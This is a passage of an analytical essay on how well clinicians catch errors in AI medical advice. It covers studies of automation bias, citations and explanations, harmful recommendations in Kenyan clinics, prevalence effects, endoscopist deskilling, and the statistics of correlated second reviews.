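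According to Sánchez, the physicians who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that training in AI literacy does not guarantee that a reviewer will reject bad advice, but because every participant had taken the course, it can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable.

### When the program flags nothing

If a program marks a harmless spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can examine the spot and dismiss it. But if the program misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

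Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

A program's error matters most for a human in the loop when it calls a cancer normal, because a cancer missed by both the program and the reader goes untreated. In the US tomosynthesis figures, radiologists missed 380 of 3,018 cancers. If a program had wrongly called all 3,018 cancers normal and its influence had doubled the radiologists' miss rate, as it roughly did in the eye-tracking study, they would have missed about 760.

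That is only an illustration, because the study had ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. But the readers' results without the program provide a baseline, which Dratsch and colleagues' figures lack, and the drop from it is large.

Insurance reviewers who read only a program's summary of a file can face a similar problem. But all the experiments in this section concern diagnosis and treatment, so the size of the effect in coverage decisions is unknown.

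### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Many medical AI tools now show the guideline or textbook passages on which they base an answer. In principle, this keeps doctors from relying on wrong answers, because they can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

Researchers built a program called CORA, which searches a library of dermatology texts and returns an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

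With CORA, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also make it possible to separate the decisions in which CORA was right from those in which it was wrong:

| Physician's answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
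|---|---:|---:|
| Right alone, still right afterwards | 467 | 31 |
| Right alone, wrong afterwards | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong alone, right afterwards | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong alone, still wrong afterwards | 61 | 44 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right 48 times on their own and 31 times after seeing CORA's answer. They abandoned 17 correct answers even though they had already committed to them in writing, which one might expect to make them harder to sway. No physician who was also wrong at first corrected the answer afterwards.

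CORA's citations seem to explain much of why some physicians abandoned a correct answer when CORA gave a wrong one, while others did not. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such decisions when none of CORA's citations appeared to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

When CORA was right, physicians' trust in its citations helped them. Those who had been wrong adopted its correct answer in 93 of 121 decisions when they thought a citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 when they did not.

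Trusting the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. The danger is in the other 7% of supported answers, which were wrong but came with a passage that looked like proof. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. A physician who finds the expected subject in the cited text may stop checking.

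The study doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. The physicians themselves rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those who had begun to doubt their own answer might have been readier to see support for CORA's. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that randomly assigned good, irrelevant and absent citations. The resistance figures also rest on only 48 decisions. For the group with a supportive citation, the 95% confidence interval for keeping the right answer runs from 17% to 53%.

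Some evidence suggests that citations can produce trust by themselves. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even though the researchers had picked the citations at random. Reported trust may differ from what physicians do, but this finding makes the causal explanation more plausible.

### Explanations

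An explanation might be easier to check than a citation, because the reviewer can compare each step with the evidence. If a program's reasoning starts from a mass in the left lung and the scan shows the mass in the right, the radiologist can discard the conclusion.

Spitzer and colleagues, whose quiz cases gave one of the earlier figures for radiologists working alone, designed their experiment mainly to compare kinds of explanation. They randomly assigned the 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

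Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The smaller gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice support this only in comparison with the list:

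| Form of advice | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---:|
| Plain diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis on it) | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped in other ways, since radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more readily and the model's answers were slightly better when it had to set out its reasoning (80% correct instead of 75%).

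The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of these the right one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can look complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. That would explain the 4 cases in which the list omitted the right diagnosis, but not the 3 in which the list included it.

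The comparison is not quite fair to the list, because the model was wrong on different cases in different formats. Some cases it got wrong only in the list may have been ones radiologists also tend to get wrong. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. Each group also had only 23 to 30 radiologists.

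An explanation may also fail to describe how the program reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a language model gives sometimes do not reflect how it made its decision, which makes them of little help in checking it. Sánchez raises the same objection to techniques that explain other kinds of AI after they have produced an answer, for example by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced it. Two such techniques can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which coloured maps of this kind led radiologists to defer to the program more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

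An explanation can help a reviewer if it contains a claim about the patient that the reviewer can check. But a fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis gives the reviewer more reasons to believe the diagnosis. Few of the explanation formats tested so far have made doctors better at rejecting wrong answers than they were when they saw only the answer.

### Harmful recommendations in Kenyan clinics

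Researchers running an experiment know in advance which advice is wrong, but in a clinic someone has to work it out afterwards from the records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Most of the staff there are clinical officers, who are not physicians but are licensed to diagnose and prescribe.

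While seeing a patient, a clinician could press a button to send the notes to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and get comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The clinician could then act on or ignore the comments. A panel of trained Kenyan physicians examined a random sample of 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024, comparing the clinician's first notes, the model's comments and the final record.

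The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, or 7.8%. It judged that the clinician had fully adopted the advice in 25 of these and partly adopted it in 42, so harmful recommendations appeared in 67 final records. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

The study can't show that the model's advice caused the 67 mistakes, because it had no comparison group of consultations without the model. Agweyu and colleagues note that a recommendation can appear in the final record because it changed the clinician's mind, or because the clinician already intended to do the same thing and had not yet written it down.

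In some cases the mistake came from the clinician. Agweyu and colleagues later checked the 37 recommendations the panel had classed as major safety concerns. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's first notes, and many were matters of judgement. One panel member had contributed 10 of the 37. The 67 is therefore better understood as an upper limit on the harmful entries those recommendations could have caused.

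Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones, and they infer that harmful guidance was much more likely to take effect. But when the model endorses a clinician's own bad plan, the clinician can "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting a correction requires changing the plan. If many of the harmful recommendations were endorsements, the gap would appear even among clinicians who ignored the model.

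The panel found safety concerns in the first notes of 547 consultations, so the model had many to catch. Its endorsements of wrong prescriptions are still a problem, because the clinician lost a chance to reconsider and may have become more confident in the prescription.

A randomized comparison of consultations with and without the model could separate these explanations, and a later section reports on a trial in Kenya.

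### Good advice that doctors don't use

Clinicians also ignore advice that would have helped. In the Kenyan records, they left a potentially harmful plan unchanged in 420 consultations, and in 362 of these the model's guidance was helpful. Across all the consultations, they made no changes in response to the model in 62%.

Some of this may be a reaction to earlier bad advice. Clinicians in the same clinics told interviewers that they lost confidence in the program when its suggestions didn't fit local conditions. It had recommended tests that the clinics could not perform, and flagged a blood oxygen level as abnormal when it was normal at Nairobi's altitude. A clinician who has seen a few comments like these may understandably skim the next one, even if it is important.

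*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 US physicians in general and emergency practice. The cases came from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

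For every case, the researchers used language models to list possible actions, and a panel of physicians, most of them specialists, rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. A plan scored well if it included the helpful actions and avoided the harmful ones, with serious mistakes counting most. Physicians wrote higher-scoring plans when they were allowed to use AI than when they were not.

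The physicians used GPT-5.4 sparingly. In the 222 cases where they consulted it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's replies alone.

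So each had thought of useful things the other had missed. That doesn't mean the physicians should have accepted every suggestion, because some were bad, and accepting them all helps only as long as the good ones outweigh the bad. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may regard as obvious or as somebody else's job, so some may not have been mistakes. The program that graded the plans also often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it.

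An earlier trial found no clear benefit from access to AI. Sánchez reports that Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

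A reviewer who rejects good advice fails as a safeguard just as much as one who accepts bad advice. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians gave 128 wrong final answers, 67 when CORA had been right and 61 when it had been wrong. If a hospital responded to the 61 errors by telling physicians to be more sceptical, it could easily increase the number of errors they make when CORA is right. The miss rate would fall and the false alarm rate would rise, and patients might not be better off. To improve both rates at once, physicians would have to become better at telling good advice from bad.

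### Accuracy can rise even if reviewers catch few errors

Supporters of AI assistance can fairly reply that it helps more than it harms. In the dermatology experiment, physicians changed almost five answers from wrong to right for each one they changed from right to wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an even more favourable example.

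In one study, eight pathologists each examined 658 lung cases twice, once with a program that displayed a suggested diagnosis and once without it. The order was random and the two readings were at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. With the program, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight pathologists improved. The less experienced ones gained 12.5 percentage points and the more experienced ones 4.4. The pathologist was wrong alone and right with the program in 477 pairs, and the reverse happened in 32.

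Pathologists replaced a right diagnosis with the program's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. The program may not have caused all of these changes, because pathologists also change their minds when they reread a slide without advice. On these figures, a patient would be much better off if the pathologist had the program.

But the harm was rare mainly because the program was rarely wrong. It displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the program's mistake in 93 of those 120 readings and was correct in 26.

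Whether assistance raises accuracy and whether the human filters out the machine's errors are separate questions. Suppose a pathologist who is right in 83% of cases copies every answer from a program that is right in 98%. Their accuracy rises by 15 percentage points, but they catch none of the program's errors. If a trial reported only the rise in accuracy, this pathologist would look like an excellent reviewer.

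Real doctors are more selective than that. When the physicians in the dermatology study had the right answer and CORA did not, they gave way 35% of the time. When it was the other way round, they gave way 64% of the time, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Even so, both studies imply high miss rates:

| | Dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|
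| Decisions in which the program was wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Of these, doctor right without the program | 48 (52%) | 39 at most (33%) |
| Of these, doctor right with the program | 31 (34%) | 26 (22%) |
| Miss rate | 66% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | about 7% |

The doctors let through two-thirds of the wrong outputs in one study and more than three-quarters in the other. These rates are imprecise. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings presumably come from only 15 cases, and a different 15 could have given a different result.

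The two studies also differ in why reviewers missed the errors. In lung pathology, the pathologist had also been wrong alone on 81 of the 93 readings that matched the program's mistake. Most of those failures belong under the first condition, that the reviewer must be able to find the error unaided, and hiding the program's answer would not have prevented them. In dermatology, the physicians had known the right answer to more than half of the questions that CORA got wrong, but they got 17 of these wrong after seeing its advice. Hiding CORA's answer would have prevented those 17 errors, but it would also have prevented the 110 corrections.

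Working with the program also raised the pathologists' average confidence from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10, and their agreement with one another from 0.55 to 0.76 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Much of this is probably justified, because they were right more often. But eight people who have all seen the same suggestion will tend to agree even when it is wrong, so a hospital should not treat their agreement as confirmation of the program's answer.

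The distinction matters most when a program performs worse than expected. In the lung trial, pathologists missed the program's errors in 94 of 5,264 readings, or 1.8%. If a new scanner or a different group of patients caused the program to be wrong in 10% of cases, and pathologists still missed 78% of its errors, the figure would be 7.8%. Pathologists might grow suspicious and catch more of the errors, but there is reason to doubt that they would notice quickly. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which clinicians could not have discovered by seeing its alerts one patient at a time.

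A hospital needs to test its reviewers on outputs it knows are wrong to find out whether they would catch such errors. Few published studies would help. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. They recommend that researchers report separately what happens when the clinician and the program disagree, especially when the program is wrong.

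## Why reviewers miss rare errors and lose practice at finding them

A hospital that tests its reviewers on a batch full of known errors may overestimate how many they catch at work, because people find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common. Several experiments on wrong advice have this weakness, because the researchers included far more errors than reviewers usually see at work. Reviewers may also lose skill over the years if a program finds most of the errors for them.

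### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

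Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation, which is that people who rarely find a target start to demand stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner when they haven't seen one. They also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses may have a simpler cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get so used to answering "absent" that they respond too quickly.

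Misses can become much more common when targets are extremely rare. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, who reported the research in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, note that architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A program also makes many kinds of errors, so a reviewer may dismiss harmless false marks every day but almost never see the kind of missed bleed that matters most.

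Professionals also show the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and describes it as stubborn.

### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms with fictitious names to the normal workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each test scan went to one of fourteen radiologists who had agreed to take part, and none reported recognizing a test scan. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study.

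| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The radiologists could see most of the cancers they had missed in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

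In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers warn that the 30% is not the hospital's ordinary miss rate. They chose the cases, and some were scans that an earlier radiologist had called normal a year or two before another scan revealed the cancer.

The two phases differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one took place during clinical work and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought real patients depended on them. That is a fair reply, but other differences between a busy clinic and a session set aside for reading could still have affected the result. A cleaner experiment would be hard to run. Radiologists would notice if half of a clinic's patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would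 require them to read thousands of normal scans.

The result suggests that the objection that test sets exaggerate everyday error doesn't always hold. Filling a test with difficult cases makes reviewers look worse than they are, but filling it with cancers can have the opposite effect. To learn how its reviewers perform, a hospital has to keep errors in the test about as rare as they are at work.

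When a program sorts scans before a radiologist reads them, cancers can become even rarer in part of the workload. At the US rate for tomosynthesis, 10,000 scans contain about 66 cancers, or about one in 150. Suppose a program flags 60 of those cancers along with 800 scans without cancer. About one in 14 flagged scans then has cancer, compared with six of the 9,140 cleared scans, or about one in 1,500. Evidence from visual search suggests that a radiologist who reads both groups would be more alert in the flagged group and would miss a larger share of the cancers in the cleared group, which are the ones the program missed.

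The same reasoning suggests that insurance physicians who see only doubtful requests are less exposed to the effect. In Texas, WISeR's physicians apparently approved more than half of the requests they reviewed, so disagreement was common. But these experiments tested people searching images, which is a different task from reading a patient's file.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes operators worse at the two jobs it leaves them. They have to check that the system is working correctly, and take over or call for help if it isn't.

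People are poor at monitoring because little happens for long periods. In experiments where people watch a display for infrequent signals, their attention fluctuates and they miss signals that then disappear. A doctor reviewing a scan has an advantage over a plant operator because the image stays on the screen for as long as the doctor wants. But Evans and colleagues note that people miss rare targets even when they can take as long as they like.

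Taking over requires skills that people keep through use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the process rather than controlling it may have become inexperienced again. Inner Airmanship (2018), an aviation website, quotes Bainbridge's point that operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. They arguably need more skill than before, though they have had less practice.

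The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks could not be automated, which may be an arbitrary collection. A clinician whose program handles the clear cases may similarly be left with borderline biopsies. This work offers few chances to see the ordinary range of tissue that makes a strange sample stand out. Gitau makes this argument about pathologists who check a program's classification of bone marrow cells. Hospitals want the program partly because experts are scarce, but relying on it could make the remaining experts less able to notice its mistakes.

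Gitau offers no data, and the comparison with a plant operator has limits. A pathologist who examines every slide before looking at the program's answer still gets practice, but one who only glances at the slide to confirm the answer may get much less. Researchers therefore have to measure whether skill actually declines, and most of the measurements so far come from colonoscopy.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

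In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist can remove them during the procedure. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI programs mark possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

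Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The centres used the program on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it from before and after the endoscopists began using it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

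Before the AI program arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In about three months after it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days when the program was on, the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only those days with the days when it was off would suggest that the program brought a gain of about three points, although the endoscopists had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have inflated the benefit of AI in some randomized trials.

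The detection rate falls if endoscopists look less carefully, but also if fewer patients have adenomas. It doesn't measure how often endoscopists miss adenomas, because nobody knows how many patients had one that the endoscopist overlooked. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The centres were also much busier in the second period, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and they used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said this workload could explain the lower rate. He also doubted that doctors with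 decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a program reliably marks polyps, an endoscopist may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They regard this as harmless unless an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the program is absent or misleading. For a human in the loop, that exception covers the main case, since the reviewer is there to catch the program when it misleads. The study also had no data on how long endoscopists spent examining the bowel, so it can't show where their attention went.

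In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian study has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

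| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced endoscopists improved while they had the program. Afterwards, they kept no clear benefit but were no worse than at the start.

The study doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced group, I calculate from the confidence interval that the data are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced endoscopists performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experience they gained during the study could have hidden a loss. In Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), a retrospective comparison of six endoscopists, those who had trained with AI went on to do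 better on quality measures, so early exposure to an AI program may even help.

The timing of the measurements may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the program is gone. If so, a month-long software failure would be less worrying, but reviewers at a hospital that uses the program every day would stay in the state that the Polish study measured. Neither study tested how often endoscopists found the polyps that the program had overlooked.

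### A better machine and a worse filter

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a machine improves, either because errors become rare or because the reviewers lose practice. Fewer errors may reach patients all the same. The figures below are invented, and each column covers 1,000 outputs that a person reviews:

| | Weaker machine | Better machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
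| Reviewer's miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 5 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 5 |
| Outputs reviewed for each error corrected | 12.5 | 200 |
| Highest false alarm rate at which review doesn't add to total error | 8.9% | 0.5% |

Patients are safer with the better machine, even though its reviewer misses half the errors. If the reviewer still missed only 20%, two errors would remain instead of five, so the loss of vigilance leaves three more errors per 1,000 patients.

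Review also achieves much less with the better machine. If each output takes three minutes to check, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours with either machine, which is under 40 minutes per corrected error with the weaker machine and ten hours with the better one. The reviewer must also leave almost all correct outputs unchanged. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer of the better machine would correct five errors and introduce about ten. People tend to raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, but the clinic's radiologists still wrongly flagged a fifth of the healthy test scans.

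A small improvement in a machine's accuracy could do harm if it leads reviewers to relax a great deal. If the number of wrong outputs fell from 100 to 60 but reviewers' miss rate rose from 20% to 40%, 24 errors would get past review instead of 20. Fewer errors reach patients only if the machine's error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewers' miss rate rises.

Review can still be worthwhile when the reviewer misses 50% of errors. The five errors it corrects might include a missed bleed, and in some settings finding one would justify ten hours of a doctor's time. The low yield also depends on the machine staying as good as it is. If a software update brought the number of wrong outputs back to 100 and the reviewer still missed half, 50 errors would reach patients. That is more than twice as many as with the weaker machine and its more alert reviewer, but half as many as with no reviewer.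 The reviewer might become more alert as errors became common again, as the radiologists did in the test session, but they had been told that they were in a study.

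## When a second check adds protection and when it repeats the first mistake

If a hospital's reviewer misses 20% of a program's errors and a second reviewer catches 80% of those, only 4% get past both. In practice, a second reviewer who is just as good as the first usually catches less than 80% of them, because a similar person has already missed those errors.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that each of two checks misses a share m of all errors. If the checks are independent, a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. The second then misses a share m of the errors that the first let through, and both miss m × m = m². If their misses have a correlation of r, the second check's miss rate on those errors becomes m + r(1 − m). Multiplying by m gives the share that gets past both:

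both miss = m × [m + r(1 − m)] = m² + r·m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both checks miss exactly the same errors. With m = 20%:

| Correlation (r) | Second check's miss rate on errors the first let through | Errors that both miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

If a first check catches 80 out of 100 errors, it lets 20 through. A second check with the same catch rate will catch 16 of those 20 if its misses are independent of the first check's, but only eight if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A hospital could not distinguish these cases by testing each check separately, because the second check would catch 80 out of 100 errors in both. If the second check is best at catching the errors the first tends to miss, the correlation can be negative, and then fewer than four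 of the 100 errors get past both checks.

A second check also adds false alarms. If either check can stop a case, and each wrongly stops 10% of sound cases, together they stop 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% when the false alarms are independent. If their false alarms are correlated, the total is lower because the two checks stop more of the same cases. At r = 0.5, they stop 14.5% of sound cases.

The hospital can choose a different rule for combining the checks. It could require both reviewers to object before a case stops, or use arbitration, in which a third reviewer settles disagreements. The table assumes that all the checks are independent and equally accurate:

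| Rule | Errors that get through | Sound cases stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 20% | 10% |
| Two checks, either can stop the case | 4% | 19% |
| Two checks, both must object | 36% | 1% |
| Two checks, a third settles disagreements | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Only arbitration improves on the single check in both columns, and it takes more reviewing time. If either check can stop a case, the number of sound cases stopped for each extra error caught depends on how common errors are. When 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the second check stops 80 more errors and 855 more sound cases. That may be acceptable if stopping a case means another look at a scan, but not if it means refusing treatment.

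### Why the same errors get past both

The idea of stacking imperfect checks is familiar in many hospitals from the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist. In this model, each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm occurs when the holes in every slice happen to line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by the people doing the work, from latent conditions, such as thin staffing or a badly written procedure, which come from decisions made earlier and elsewhere.

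Four layers of review that each stop 80% of errors would let through only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of them if the layers failed independently. Latent conditions are a reason to doubt that they do, since one decision can create the same weakness in every layer. For example, if an insurer requires six weeks of treatment before an MRI of the spine, its software, nurse and medical director may all apply the rule and refuse the same patient who needs the scan. Those three layers protect that patient no better than one would. An appeal might get around the rule, but few people appeal, so that layer is usually missing.

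Reviewers can make the same mistakes without sharing a rule. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a computer program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that this should be expected, because some inputs are harder than others and even systems with different designs tend to fail on the hard ones.

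The effect can be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are easy to spot and 20 are hard, and that each of two reviewers misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 4 + 16 = 20 errors. If they never communicate and their chances of missing any given error are independent, both still miss 0.2 easy errors and 12.8 hard ones. That is 13 in all, while m² gives only four. The correlation between their misses is about 0.56, and it comes entirely from some errors being harder to spot than others. Telling the reviewers to work separately would not reduce it, but a different kind of evidence might, such as a further scan or a call to the patient's doctor.

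Shared information has a similar effect. If two physicians read the same summary of a file, and the summary leaves out the decisive fact in 10% of the wrong decisions, both will probably miss those errors however carefully they read. Physicians who trained together may also share mistaken beliefs. Blind second review, in which the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's conclusion, prevents that conclusion from influencing the second reviewer but doesn't fix an incomplete summary or shared mistaken beliefs.

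### Second opinions on biopsies

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, reused the 6,900 readings from the breast biopsy study to simulate second opinions. They formed every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reading decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted. No pathologist had seen another's reading.

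When every biopsy received a second opinion, the share of diagnoses that differed from the expert panel's fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. This is a clear improvement, but more than 70% of the discrepancies remained.

The benign biopsies show how far the mistakes overlapped. Single pathologists read 12.9% of them as something more serious. In one strategy, a second pathologist looked only at biopsies that the first had read as atypia or worse, and the rate fell to 6.0%. If the pathologists' mistakes had been unrelated, a first overreading would have survived only when at least one of two further readers happened to overread the slide as well:

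0.129 × (1 − 0.871 × 0.871) ≈ 3.1%

The actual rate was about twice that. Some benign slides evidently misled several pathologists, each working alone.

For atypia, though, single pathologists disagreed with the panel on 52.2% of biopsies, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy. Voting works well when each voter is usually right, and on atypia the average pathologist wasn't. If three unrelated readings were each too low 35% of the time and too high 17% of the time, as single readings were, the middle one would still be wrong about 36% of the time, so overlapping mistakes aren't needed to explain the high rate.

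About two-thirds of US pathology laboratories have policies on second review, and most of these policies require it for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. In the simulation, this policy barely changed the result (23.9%, P = 0.25), because pathologists already agreed well on invasive cancer. It also can't help a patient whose cancer the first pathologist called benign, since nobody orders the second review. A laboratory may still want to confirm a diagnosis that leads to major surgery, but the policy is unlikely to find many errors.

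The choice of reader made more difference. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week disagreed with the panel in 21.5% of readings when they worked alone and in 14.3% when others with the same caseload gave second and third opinions. Elmore and colleagues also found that second opinions helped even when the first pathologist had not wanted one, though less than when the first pathologist was unsure about the biopsy.

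*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* analyzed skin biopsies of moles and melanomas. Second opinions on every biopsy reduced the overall discrepancy rate only from 47.9% to 44.8%. They halved the share of lesions that pathologists read as more serious than they were, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share read as less serious than they were stayed at about 42%.

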